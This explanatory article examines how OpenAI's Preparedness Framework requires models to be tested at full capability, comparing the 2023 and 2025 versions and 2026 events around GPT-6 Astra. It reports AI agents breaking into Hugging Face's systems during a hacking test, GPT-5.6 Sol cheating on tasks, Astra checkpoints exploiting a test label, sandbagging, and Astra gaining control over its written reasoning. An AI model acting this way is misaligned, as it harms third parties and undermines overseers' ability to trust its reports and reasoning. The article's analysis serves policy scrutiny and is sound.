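# How OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires models to be tested at their most capable, without safeguards

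## What the Preparedness Framework is and why test scores matter

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's policy for measuring dangerous abilities in its AI models and deciding what protections they require. OpenAI published the first version in December 2023 and the second in April 2025, and it was still rating its models against version 2 in September 2026. The policy covers only very large harms, which OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI deals with lesser harms under its other rules.

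OpenAI reserves its strongest protections for models that its tests show are capable enough to need them. If the tests miss some of a model's abilities, the model could go without protections it needs.

### How protections can hide ability

A language model begins as a large collection of adjustable numbers. In the first stage of training, a program adjusts those numbers until the model predicts text well, and the model learns much of what the text contains, including virology and software security. OpenAI then trains its models further by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more likely. This is how the models learn to reason at length before answering, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). (A system card is the safety report that OpenAI publishes with a model; it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.) Developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints,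 during training. Two checkpoints of one model can differ a lot in what they can do and in which requests they refuse.

A model with only this much training tends to help with any request it can. The developer therefore adds protections, which OpenAI called mitigations in 2023 and now mostly calls safeguards. Further training teaches the model to refuse certain requests or give a deliberately harmless partial answer. Outside the model, classifiers (programs that detect harmful content) screen requests and replies and block some of them. Staff investigate suspicious accounts and ban them, and OpenAI may limit the riskiest functions to customers it has vetted.

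Refusal training changes how a model responds to a question but usually doesn't remove its ability to answer. OpenAI lists erasing knowledge as a separate technique. Jailbreaks, which are prompts people write to get past refusals, would be of little use if the ability were gone.

On a test, however, a refusal scores the same as a wrong answer. For one of its biology tests of Astra, OpenAI used 60 multiple-choice questions that it had written with the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific about the practical know-how involved in making a biological weapon. The expert baseline is 80%, which OpenAI uses as its warning mark. Astra scored 63.33%, which on its own would place it well below the experts. When OpenAI counted every refusal and every deliberately incomplete answer as correct, the score rose to 90.00%. That raised the number of correct answers from 38 to 54, so Astra held back on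 about 16 questions. The adjusted score is an upper bound, since Astra might have got some of those 16 wrong. But it needed only ten of them to reach the warning mark, and it had answered 38 of the other 44 correctly.

A model can score low because it refuses a task, or because it lacks good instructions, the right tools or enough time. Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do, through better prompts, more computation or further training. A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts.

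Capability tests therefore need different conditions from ordinary safety tests, which measure how the released product behaves. When OpenAI updated an earlier model, GPT-5.6, in August 2026, it ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting because most people use the model that way. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) explains that the company ran the capability tests at the highest setting to find the upper limit of what the model could do.

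### The dangers and the two thresholds

In version 2, OpenAI tracks three capability areas: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To qualify, a danger has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI removed persuasion, which was on the 2023 list, because it judged that persuasion did not meet these criteria. It moved nuclear and radiological threats to a list of areas for further research.

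Each area has two thresholds. High means that a model significantly increases a danger that already exists. Critical means a meaningful risk of a kind of threat without precedent. The definitions are fairly concrete. (A zero-day exploit, in the cybersecurity row, is an attack through a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.)

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives a person with basic technical training meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, in making a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, with laboratory equipment attached, carries out the whole making of a biological threat with no human involved |
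| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the search for useful flaws and their exploitation | Finds and builds zero-day exploits of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and executes new kinds of attack from a general goal alone |
| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving each OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, against a 2024 baseline | Automates AI research fully: a superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months |

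If a model is rated High in biology or cybersecurity, OpenAI must have working safeguards against misuse before releasing it to the public. OpenAI must also guard the model's files more closely during development, since a thief who copied them could run the model without the company's filters. For a model rated High in cybersecurity, OpenAI must also have safeguards against harmful actions the model takes on its own before using it on a large scale inside the company. A High rating in self-improvement requires only the tighter security for the model's files.

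A model at the Critical level must have sufficient safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In all three areas, OpenAI also committed to halt further development until it had specified what safeguards would meet a Critical standard. Version 2 did not define that standard. In April 2025 OpenAI had no model at that level, and it expected to update the policy before it had one. It has since rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity, as it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026).

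The 2023 version had four risk levels, from low to critical, and OpenAI was to score each model twice, before and after mitigations. OpenAI (2023) allowed release only if the score after mitigations was medium or lower, so a model that scored high without them could still be released if they lowered its score enough. This makes the contrast with the newer version smaller than Fortune (2025) made it sound. Fortune presented the change as a loosening, reporting that OpenAI had earlier ruled out releasing anything above medium risk and would now consider releasing high-risk models with suitable precautions.

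### From test to decision

Under version 2, when a new model is nearly ready for release, OpenAI staff first run a set of automated tests. Each test has an indicative threshold, a score that OpenAI sets in advance as a sign that the model may have reached High or Critical. Staff compile the results, along with anything that affects how to interpret them, into a Capabilities Report. They send it to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of OpenAI leaders from across the company.

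The group uses the scores to help judge whether the model has crossed a threshold, but the scores alone don't determine its decision. The group can also ask for a deep dive, which might involve experts trying to get dangerous help from the model, laboratory studies, or an assessment by an outside organisation.

If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also needs a Safeguards Report. The report describes how the release could lead to severe harm, the protections against each of those paths, the evidence that the protections work, and the remaining risk. The group may then recommend release, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or call for stronger ones. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, considers the recommendation and makes the decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review that decision and demand further reports, and the board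 can reverse the decision.

The Safety Advisory Group may have limited power to restrain OpenAI's leadership. The leadership appoints the group's members and chair and can make decisions without its participation. OpenAI says explicitly that the group cannot "filibuster". In 2023 OpenAI said the leadership would consult the board on those appointments, but version 2 omits that promise. Only the board has a binding check on the chief executive, and it presumably learns about a model mostly from reports by the company's own staff.

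It has also become less clear who runs the tests. In 2023 OpenAI gave the job to a dedicated Preparedness team, but version 2 refers only to "our team". The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team in July 2026. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. By November OpenAI was describing a safety review at each stage, from research through internal use to public release. Its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), whereas under version 2 the group reviews every release that the policy covers. The word "may" could be loose drafting or could mean that the group now sees fewer cases.

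### Two ways to be wrong

If a score understates a model's capabilities, OpenAI may release a dangerous model without the safeguards that a High rating would have required. The Safety Advisory Group may see results below the indicative thresholds and recommend no further action, in which case nobody checks the model again and the mistake may go unnoticed. The mistake can also spread to other models, because OpenAI ordinarily asks for no additional safety measures on a model that it fine-tunes or distils (trains as a smaller imitation) from one it has already found to be below High. Waiting for harm to reveal the error would be unwise, because OpenAI tracks only dangers whose harms are immediate or can't be remedied.

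A score that is too high delays work, wastes money and makes models less useful. Events in the summer of 2026 give some idea of the scale. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, and it paused whatever work on the model did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models themselves. OpenAI had also stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks, and it did not restart its largest run until 28 August. It warned customers that the extra checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including the work of people who defend computer systems.

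The rating was only one reason OpenAI tightened its controls. Another was that in July, AI agents it was running on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the break-in, which suggests that the agents were running without them. Testing a model without safeguards is itself risky. OpenAI later concluded that Astra really was Critical, so by its own account the caution was warranted. A mistaken rating would have imposed much the same burdens unnecessarily.

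More testing can at least reveal an overestimate. For example, OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology as a precaution, but allows that laboratory studies may change that conclusion. The harder problem is that delay hurts OpenAI immediately and with certainty, while an underestimate would mostly harm other people and might never harm anyone. A company in that position has some reason to be content with a low score.

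Testing errors tend to lower a model's score. Refusals, clumsy prompts, missing tools and short time limits all reduce it, so an evaluator who simply runs the questions on a finished product will tend to get a number that is too low. Fewer things raise a score, but it does happen. Astra got a perfect result on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into attacks, and OpenAI suspects that the model had encountered some of those flaws in training.

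### Timeline

- December 2023: OpenAI publishes the first version, which it labels a beta, with four risk levels.
- April 2025: OpenAI publishes version 2, with three tracked areas and the High and Critical thresholds.
- May 2026: OpenAI (2026) announces a separate Frontier Governance Framework for California and EU rules, and keeps the Preparedness Framework as its foundation.
- August 2026: OpenAI announces that Astra may be Critical in cybersecurity, and then that it will revise the Preparedness Framework.

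## What the 2023 and 2025 versions require

Both versions of the Preparedness Framework commit OpenAI to measuring dangerous abilities in a model that isn't holding back. They differ on how hard the testers have to push, how often they have to test, and whether anyone outside the company has to check. The table compares OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) with version 2. (Effective compute, in the second row, is the computing power that goes into training a model, adjusted for improvements in method.)

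| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Model tested | Base models with tailored prompts, plus versions fine-tuned for each kind of misuse, all without mitigations | A version approximating what the attacker in OpenAI's threat model could extract: highest settings, almost no refusals, the best available scaffolds, and fine-tuning where attackers would have the access to do it |
| Timing | Before, during and after training, including at every more than twofold rise in effective compute | Before deployment; on earlier checkpoints only if forecasts and threat models justify it |
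| Scoring | The same tests run twice, giving one risk level before mitigations and another after | One finding on capability, then a separate Safeguards Report |
| Audits | Independent third parties audit the results | Third parties test the model if OpenAI thinks the release warrants it and a tester is available |
| Models derived from other models | No exemption | Ordinarily no additional safety measures if the parent model was below High |

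### Which model OpenAI has to test

In 2023 OpenAI wanted its tests to cover the "worst known case", a model tailored to the danger being tested. Testers would write prompts to get the most out of the base model, which has had only the first stage of training. They would also fine-tune a separate version for each kind of misuse. To test for help with hacking, for instance, they might train a copy further on hacking tasks, with no mitigations in place. OpenAI reasoned that fine-tuning and custom prompts can bring out ability in one field that a general-purpose version wouldn't show.

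In a hypothetical scenario at the end of the 2023 document, OpenAI's staff discover a much better way of prompting. They redo their estimates and now expect a model still in training to reach the critical level in cybersecurity within six months. The estimates change only because the staff have learned how to get more out of the model. OpenAI then halts work on the model until it has mitigations that will reduce the risk.

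In the 2025 version, OpenAI instead starts from a threat model, an account of who might cause a harm and how. It says its tests are meant to approximate the full capability that the adversary in the threat model could extract from the deployment candidate, the version OpenAI intends to release. Testers should use the highest-capability settings and the best scaffolds available at the time. They should also use a version of the model that almost never refuses on these tests for safety reasons, which may mean making a separate variant. Whether they should fine-tune the model depends on what access OpenAI expects attackers to have. OpenAI gives the example of a model whose weights, the numbers that make it up, it plans to publish. Testers should fine-tune such a model because anyone else could.

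The biggest change in the testing requirement concerns the special fine-tuned versions that OpenAI promised in 2023. The 2025 text doesn't clearly require them for products that OpenAI runs on its own computers and customers reach over the internet, which are most of its products.

The 2025 wording is better in other respects. The 2023 phrase "without any mitigations" covered refusals but gave testers no way to tell whether they had eliminated them. The 2025 version refers to a negligible refusal rate on the tests themselves, which testers can measure. The 2023 emphasis on base models is also outdated, because OpenAI's current models gain much of their skill from reinforcement learning, which comes after the base model. Testing only the base model, even with clever prompts, would miss that skill, which the deployment candidate includes.

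The 2025 wording is softer, though. In 2023, OpenAI wrote that it "will be running" its tests on fine-tuned versions of its models. In 2025, it wrote that its evaluations "are intended to approximate" what an attacker could do, and its list of changes says only that it "will consider a range of techniques". It would be hard to show that OpenAI had broken this last commitment, because it requires OpenAI only to consider the techniques.

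### Three standards for "most capable"

Testing a model at its most capable could mean at least three things. The worst known case is what skilled people with full access can get out of the model when they apply the best current techniques to a single danger. The high end of expected attacker effort is what a determined outsider could get out of it with the access outsiders will have. The true maximum is the most that anyone could ever get out of it, including by methods not yet invented.

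Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI's own staff can fine-tune a model until it solves 70% of a set of hacking tasks, while a capable criminal with a customer account, a good scaffold and a working jailbreak can get it to solve 55%. The 2023 policy requires OpenAI to estimate the first score, and the 2025 policy requires it to estimate the second. If a new kind of scaffold published two years later lets the same model solve 80%, neither policy requires the original estimate to have included that gain.

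Neither version could require testers to establish a model's true maximum capability, because however many times a model fails a task, another prompt might have worked. The word "known" in the 2023 phrase limits the requirement to techniques available at the time. OpenAI is more explicit in the 2025 version, where it regards any one-time attempt at elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use. The introduction to that version mentions measuring "the full extent of model capabilities", which taken literally would be the true maximum, but a later section narrows this to what the adversary could extract.

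A similar argument came up in the discussion of *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, an essay by former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler. One participant objected that the most capable version of a model doesn't exist yet when the company releases it, because other people later fine-tune it and build scaffolds for it. The reply was that this is true, but companies sometimes already have specialised versions in-house and don't seem to test those either. That reply seems right, since being unable to test future versions is no reason to skip a stronger version the company already has.

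Rating a model by what the expected attacker could do with it, rather than by the worst case known, fits some of the policy's purposes badly, though it has an advantage. Under the worst-case standard, if OpenAI rates a model High because of a fine-tuned version that no outsider could produce, it will impose expensive safeguards against a danger that its customers don't pose.

One of these is theft. A High rating also requires tighter security for the model's files, and a thief who copied them could fine-tune the model. If OpenAI tests the model with only a customer's access, it may rate the model too low to require the security that would have stopped the thief. OpenAI could avoid this by counting thieves among the expected attackers in its capability tests, but it's unclear from version 2 whether it does. The 2023 policy avoided the problem by basing the level of security on the score for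 the unmitigated, specially tailored model.

AI self-improvement is another awkward case because it need not involve an outside attacker. OpenAI's own researchers would be the ones using a model to speed up the company's AI research, and they can fine-tune it however they like. On a sensible reading, the rule about expected access should therefore require testers to fine-tune the model too, though OpenAI doesn't say so explicitly.

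### When the tests have to happen

In 2023 OpenAI promised to test models continually, as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in ability. For example, it would test after a twofold rise in effective compute or a major algorithmic breakthrough. The Preparedness team was to report monthly to the Safety Advisory Group, the leadership and the board.

Version 2 requires a round of automated tests before release. OpenAI will test an earlier checkpoint only if its forecasts and threat models suggest that the model could pose a severe risk while still in development.

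OpenAI wrote in version 2 that advances in reasoning let it improve its models more often and with less training than before, so it needed automated tests that could keep up. This was a reason to move away from counting compute, since a model might become much more capable without its training compute doubling, and a rule based on doubling would miss the change. But in 2023 the doubling was only an example of a general rule to test whenever a model's capabilities might have changed noticeably. That rule would have covered reasoning models, and OpenAI dropped it too.

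The newer arrangement is also a little circular. Staff test early if they forecast danger, but the best evidence for a forecast would be an early test. This matters most for the Critical level, where OpenAI must have safeguards during development. If the first proper test comes shortly before release, the company may discover that it has spent months developing a model that needed those safeguards all along. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, made a related complaint in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* (2025), arguing that pauses and Critical safeguards have to come before a model reaches the Critical level.

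In the one case where this has come up, OpenAI tested before the end of development. It based its August 2026 warning about Astra partly on internal evaluations from the previous few days, weeks before the model's release. So staff can use the 2025 rule to catch a dangerous model early, though this depends largely on whether they choose to.

### Why OpenAI dropped the second score

The 2023 policy required two scores, one before mitigations and one after. The first guided security, and the second determined whether OpenAI could release the model or develop it further. Safety reports from the period use these labels. In OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card*, for example, the Safety Advisory Group recommended a rating of Medium for a model marked "Pre-Mitigation".

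In the list of changes at the end of version 2, OpenAI calls re-running capability tests on the safeguarded model a "flawed approach". It doesn't explain the flaw, but Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety policies, does in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025). Safeguards usually work when a person asks for something directly, but fail when the person uses a jailbreak. For example, a model might answer 140 out of 200 dangerous questions without mitigations, but only four after refusal training. The second score makes the danger look almost gone, yet a user with a good jailbreak can still get the other 136 answers.

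In the 2023 version, OpenAI also asked for the worst known case after mitigations, which its testers could have read as an instruction to try jailbreaks. Capability tests are still a poor way to evaluate safeguards. OpenAI needs to know how much work it takes to beat a safeguard, but a capability test counts how many questions the model answers. Some important protections, such as banning accounts or vetting customers, wouldn't affect a test score.

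Version 2 suggests more direct evidence, such as how often experts can defeat the safeguards with a given amount of effort, how long staff take to fix a known jailbreak, or how many accounts a tester can open without detection. This evidence goes into the Safeguards Report. Stein-Perlman thinks version 2 as a whole explains how tests and protections fit together more clearly than the old version, and it is clearer on this point. In the same essay, Stein-Perlman complains that OpenAI never says how strong the evidence has to be.

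The change makes the remaining capability test more important. Under the 2023 version, good mitigations could lower a model's official score. Under the 2025 version, a model rated High stays High whatever protections OpenAI adds, and the company has to argue separately that the protections are enough. It only has to make that argument if the model scores High or above on the capability test.

### From promised audits to optional ones

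In the 2023 document, OpenAI promised unconditionally that qualified, independent third parties would audit the test results and the corresponding mitigations. The auditors would either reproduce OpenAI's findings or review its methods, with the stated aim of accurate reporting.

OpenAI promised outside audits but set no minimum frequency. The Safety Advisory Group was to decide how often they took place, and the leadership or the board could also request them. In the hypothetical cases at the end of the document, an outside audit confirms that the mitigations work, but each time OpenAI adds in brackets that this assumes "qualified and effective auditors can be found".

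The 2025 version puts the conditions for third-party testing in the main text. If OpenAI thinks a release warrants deeper testing, it will work with third parties to evaluate the model "when available and feasible". These third parties run separate tests on the model, whereas an auditor under the 2023 version would have checked OpenAI's own tests, including whether its staff had tried hard enough. The closest remaining provision to a review of OpenAI's methods lets the Safety Advisory Group seek an independent expert's opinion on the evidence before it.

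Stein-Perlman argues that OpenAI had ignored the old clause, and so calls the new one "weaker but more honest". Mowshowitz is more critical of its loopholes. OpenAI can decline to invite any outsiders, or it can give them very little time and then ignore what they find.

### Models made from other models

Version 2 applies to any deployment that has a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold, if no existing Safeguards Report addresses the risks. This includes every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, AI agents it uses only internally if they are a big enough step forward, and significant changes in how people can use an existing model. Letting customers fine-tune a model for the first time could be such a change.

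A footnote narrows the scope by exempting models that OpenAI fine-tunes or distils from one already below High, and it extends this exemption to quantized models. Quantizing a model means storing its numbers less precisely so that it takes less computing power to run. The exemption no longer applies if there is reason to believe that the model's abilities have grown significantly.

This is sensible for quantized models, since rounding a model's numbers is unlikely to make it more capable, and distilled models mostly imitate a larger one. Fine-tuning is different, because people often do it to make a model better at something. A company that fine-tunes a model on biology has some reason to expect it to improve at biology, and the footnote leaves OpenAI to judge when that reason is good enough. The main text has the same difficulty. It covers distilled models and small updates that show "unexpectedly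 significant increases in capability", but it's not obvious how anyone would notice an unexpected increase without running the tests.

In the same week that it published version 2, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quotes Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US non-profit, who said companies had used technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish evaluations of powerful recent models. CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing* reports that when a reporter asked about OpenAI's policy on GPT-4.1, a spokesperson pointed to the scope clause of version 2 and to a 2023 post in which OpenAI had said it would prioritise testing models more powerful than the current industry frontier.

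CyberScoop's main story was that SplxAI, a security company, had found GPT-4.1 three times as likely as the older GPT-4o to stray off topic and allow misuse. SplxAI measured how well the product obeyed its instructions, so its result doesn't show whether GPT-4.1 had reached High. It does suggest that a model OpenAI regards as a minor release can behave quite differently from its predecessor.

The footnote probably covers fewer of OpenAI's models now than it did in 2025, because it applies only when the parent model is rated below High. OpenAI released its first model rated High in cybersecurity in February 2026 and says it has strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch since. For cybersecurity, the footnote doesn't apply to models derived from a High-rated parent, but they may still fall outside the policy if an existing Safeguards Report covers them.

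### Whether the promise got weaker

Goldman and Kahn report that Adler objected to OpenAI no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models, and accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". In the same thread, Adler was glad that OpenAI had released an update at all, since it was probably a lot of work and not strictly required.

"Tests of fine-tuned models" can mean two things. In 2023 OpenAI promised to make and test fine-tuned versions of a model to find out how dangerous the original could become. The footnote in version 2 is about fine-tuned models that OpenAI wants to release. News coverage conflated the two, partly because GPT-4.1 was in the headlines. Losing the first kind of test matters more for measuring a model at its most capable, since it affects the rating of every major release that OpenAI runs on its own computers.

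The word "quietly" is fair, because the list of twelve changes at the end of Version 2 doesn't mention the end of the special fine-tuned versions, the general rule of testing throughout training, or the promise of audits. In the entry on elicitation, OpenAI says that it is giving more detail about its approach. Mowshowitz warns readers not to rely on the list because it is incomplete.

OpenAI presented the revision as an improvement. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company wanted clearer operational guidance and automated tests that could keep pace with more frequent releases, with expert studies to check that those tests measure the right things. It doesn't discuss the end of routine fine-tuning.

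Stein-Perlman writes that OpenAI had already been ignoring the fine-tuning part of the 2023 promise. If so, removing it may have changed little about the tests. CyberScoop quotes Adler as saying that people can disagree about whether such tests are needed, and that it is better for OpenAI to remove a commitment than to keep it and not follow it. Adler complained, however, that the company should have been clearer about backing off.

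Removing the promise still had a downside, even though nobody was keeping it. Stein-Perlman could accuse OpenAI of ignoring its policy because he could quote the sentence. Since April 2025 the same conduct may comply with the policy, so outsiders can no longer make that argument.

Mowshowitz likes the idea of matching the tests to real attackers, but points out that the resulting rating holds only for a certain kind of access, a certain set of safeguards and the scaffolds that existed at the time. He thinks OpenAI should state those assumptions beside the rating and test again if one of them fails. Version 2 calls for a new assessment when OpenAI significantly changes the conditions of release. But other people can improve scaffolds without OpenAI changing anything, and for that case the company says only that it will watch for new techniques and reassess "as needed".

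Stein-Perlman's sharpest criticism concerns tests that show only the least a model can do. If the purpose of testing is to be confident that the model can't do more than some amount, the testers need to add what Stein-Perlman calls a safety buffer, a cautious estimate of how much higher the score would be with better elicitation. In Version 2, OpenAI says it takes the uncertainty into account but gives no size for the allowance and no method for calculating it. It comes closest when discussing sandbagging, in which a model does worse on a test than it would in real conditions. There it proposes either finding a way round the problem or using a conservative upper bound. Mowshowitz doubts that the bound would be conservative enough when it mattered.

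As a promise to test models at their most capable, version 2 is weaker than the 2023 policy, although it improves parts of the testing requirement. The 2025 text is better on refusals, settings and scaffolds, and it replaced a bad way of judging safeguards. It describes a reasonable test for a model that stays on OpenAI's computers and isn't stolen. But OpenAI gave up the fine-tuned worst case for most products and the commitment to test throughout training, and it made outside checks optional. Those parts of the 2023 policy did the most to guard against scores that were too low. Mowshowitz concluded that version 2 felt "on net like a step backwards", but that verdict covers the entire document, and most of the reasons behind it, such as the removal of persuasion, have little to do with how OpenAI runs its tests.

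### The 2026 governance document and the promised revision

OpenAI has a separate policy for California and EU rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026. It counts a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage as severe harm, a far lower threshold than the thousands of casualties in the Preparedness Framework. It also brings back harmful manipulation as a risk category, though OpenAI thinks monitoring after release suits that risk better than testing beforehand.

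The new document keeps the statement about lower bounds in nearly the same words. It also says that OpenAI allows for "appropriate safety margins" when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk. For example, OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. This partly provides the buffer Stein-Perlman wanted, but it only covers doubtful cases, and OpenAI still doesn't say how far below a threshold a model must score for the case to no longer be doubtful.

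The 2025 version has no list of measures. It refers to "state-of-the-art evaluations" but doesn't commit OpenAI to testing at the highest settings, with a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, with the best scaffolds or with fine-tuning. It mentions scaffolds only as a source of uncertainty, and it says OpenAI "may" ask outside experts for their input.

The earlier list still applies, because the Preparedness Framework stays in force alongside the new policy OpenAI wrote for regulators. But the new policy includes the general warning about elicitation without the specific steps for dealing with it.

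The governance document is stricter in two respects. For models under the EU's rules, OpenAI must update its risk report if further training materially changes what the model can do, and it must consider twice a year whether its most capable models need an update. This is a little closer to the continual testing of 2023. OpenAI must also record any important change to the document, with its reasons, in a public log within 30 days. A similar rule for the Preparedness Framework might have prevented the argument about quiet changes in April 2025.

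On 18 August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in and the first warning about Astra, OpenAI announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework. It aims to combine monitoring, alignment (getting models to behave as intended) and security across training and release. OpenAI said it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework" and intended to involve outside organisations, but it gave no date. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* described the rewriting as already under way. OpenAI's announcement discusses containing models during training at length but gives no specifics on how testers should draw out their abilities, so it's unclear whether the requirement to test a fine-tuned worst case will return.

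No new version seems to have appeared by early December 2026. When OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September, its announcement linked to the April 2025 policy and used the thresholds in it. So OpenAI had not made the update it had expected to make before any model reached that level. OpenAI also promised to review the policy at least once a year, but a review that led to no changes would satisfy that promise.

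## Choosing which version of the model to test

A thorough test of a dangerous capability can take days or weeks, and a developer can keep training the model in the meantime. When the results arrive, OpenAI may have a newer checkpoint it would rather release. It then has to decide whether the results apply well enough to the new checkpoint or whether to run the tests again.

Late in training, more reinforcement learning may make a model better at hard problems, and safety training may make it refuse more often. Other changes are hard to predict. During reinforcement learning, for example, Astra became better at controlling its chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI was still looking for the cause when it published the system card. Anyone who had checked only an early checkpoint would have trusted the finished model's written reasoning too much.

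A model can also change after its release. In August 2026, OpenAI had two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, and distinguished them by month of release. ChatGPT users got a new version, while people using ChatGPT Work or the coding tool Codex stayed on the July one.

### What "deployment candidate" demands

Version 2 calls for testing a model that doesn't refuse requests, so the tested model can differ from the released one, even though a strict reading of "deployment candidate model" would require testing the exact model that customers will use. The results must still show what an attacker could get out of the released model.

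A refusal-free copy of the candidate should show at least as much ability as the candidate itself. An earlier checkpoint is often a weaker substitute because it has had less training. Neither rule is completely reliable. In one of Astra's biology tests, the model had to predict how small changes to a human protein would affect its function. The ordinary version scored 0.40 and a refusal-free version scored 0.35, and OpenAI put the higher figure in its table. Reporting the higher score is sensible whenever testers have results from more than one version.

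The candidate can also change after the tests. If OpenAI trains the model for another week, the old results describe the previous candidate. Version 2 doesn't say how much further training makes a result out of date.

### Which versions OpenAI and outsiders tested

The table covers four releases and draws on OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025), its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and the cards for the August update and Astra. Among the outside evaluators, METR is a non-profit that measures how much work AI models can do on their own. Apollo Research looks for deception by models, SecureBio studies biological risks, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body.

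| Release | OpenAI's own capability tests | Outside evaluators | Stated difference from the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | "intermediate post-trained checkpoints", then "a final automated eval sweep on the launch candidates" | Assessors in general: "early checkpoints, as well as the final launch candidate models". METR: "earlier checkpoints" | None given for METR's checkpoints |
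| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | No checkpoint named | SecureBio: "two pre-release checkpoints" of Sol, plus a refusal-free version. UK AISI: "early access" to Sol | None given |
| GPT-5.6 update, August 2026 | Cybersecurity: "near-final, representative checkpoints". Biology: no checkpoint named. Self-improvement: not rerun | No outside capability tests reported | No "net-new training designed to advance cyber capabilities" after the tested checkpoints |
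| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | No checkpoint named for the main tests | Apollo: "a near-final, representative version". SecureBio: "pre-release" and refusal-free checkpoints | None given, beyond the word "representative" |

Where OpenAI doesn't name a checkpoint, it may well have tested the final model. But it gives only the model's name, such as "GPT-5.6 Sol" or "Astra", so readers can't tell which version produced the scores. OpenAI could fix this by adding a sentence to each card saying which version it tested.

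The procedure for o3 is the clearest of the four. OpenAI tested the model throughout its development, then repeated only the automated tests on the versions it was about to launch. METR's findings came from 15 days of testing earlier checkpoints. For tests of unsafe responses to images, OpenAI gave outside testers several checkpoints in turn and combined the results, so the combined score doesn't describe any single version.

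According to OpenAI's summary of METR's work, METR warns that tests on a fully trained model support only limited assurances about safety, and suggests testing during development too. Testing early checkpoints can also expose flaws in a test. One of OpenAI's biology tests gave the model five candidate proteins and asked which would bind to a target. The test wasn't supposed to reveal that exactly one would, but some interim checkpoints of Astra inferred this from a label in the test software containing "single_true". This was one reason OpenAI retired the test.

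For the August update, OpenAI at least described the training between the tested checkpoints and the release, but it ruled out only new training designed to improve hacking. Hacking draws on programming, patience and general problem-solving, so training meant to improve any of those might improve hacking too. The purpose of the training is therefore useful evidence of what changed, but it can't replace measuring the change. OpenAI had seen a possible side effect of this kind a month earlier, when METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated unusually often on its software tasks. OpenAI thought that training the model to be more persistent might be part of the reason.

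For Astra, even the results from a single evaluator came from different versions. SecureBio tested a pre-release checkpoint on biology question sets. It used the refusal-free checkpoint to test whether an agent could reproduce biological AI models from published papers, and that checkpoint reached 83% of the published performance. Both choices are reasonable, but the two results can't be combined to describe a single version of the model.

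### The objection and OpenAI's reply

Mowshowitz complained in December 2024 that the system card for o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, covered a different version from the one the company had released. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that former OpenAI staff objected to testing checkpoints instead of the final models. OpenAI replied that the versions were nearly identical.

The reply may be true. A company might spend the last days before a launch fixing the format of answers or teaching the model to follow instructions more closely, which wouldn't necessarily make it better at virology. Freezing a model for every round of expert testing would also cause weeks of delay. If the final version is almost the same, repeating a long study on it would waste time that the testers could spend testing something else.

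Two versions of a model can be trained in nearly the same way and still differ in what they can do. OpenAI could show whether they differ by publishing scores for both on the same tests. It is in a good position to do this when it tests intermediate checkpoints and then runs a final sweep, as it did for o3 in the month of the Financial Times report. Without those scores, outsiders, including evaluators who received only the earlier version, have to take the company's word that the versions match.

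OpenAI's own experts were stricter about the software that Astra attacked. They asked the model to find and exploit unknown flaws in a web browser, and it succeeded after 29 hours. They then realised that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release. To check whether the result carried over, they had Astra try again on the official version, and it adapted the attack in another 12 hours.

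### How chance can hide a real gain

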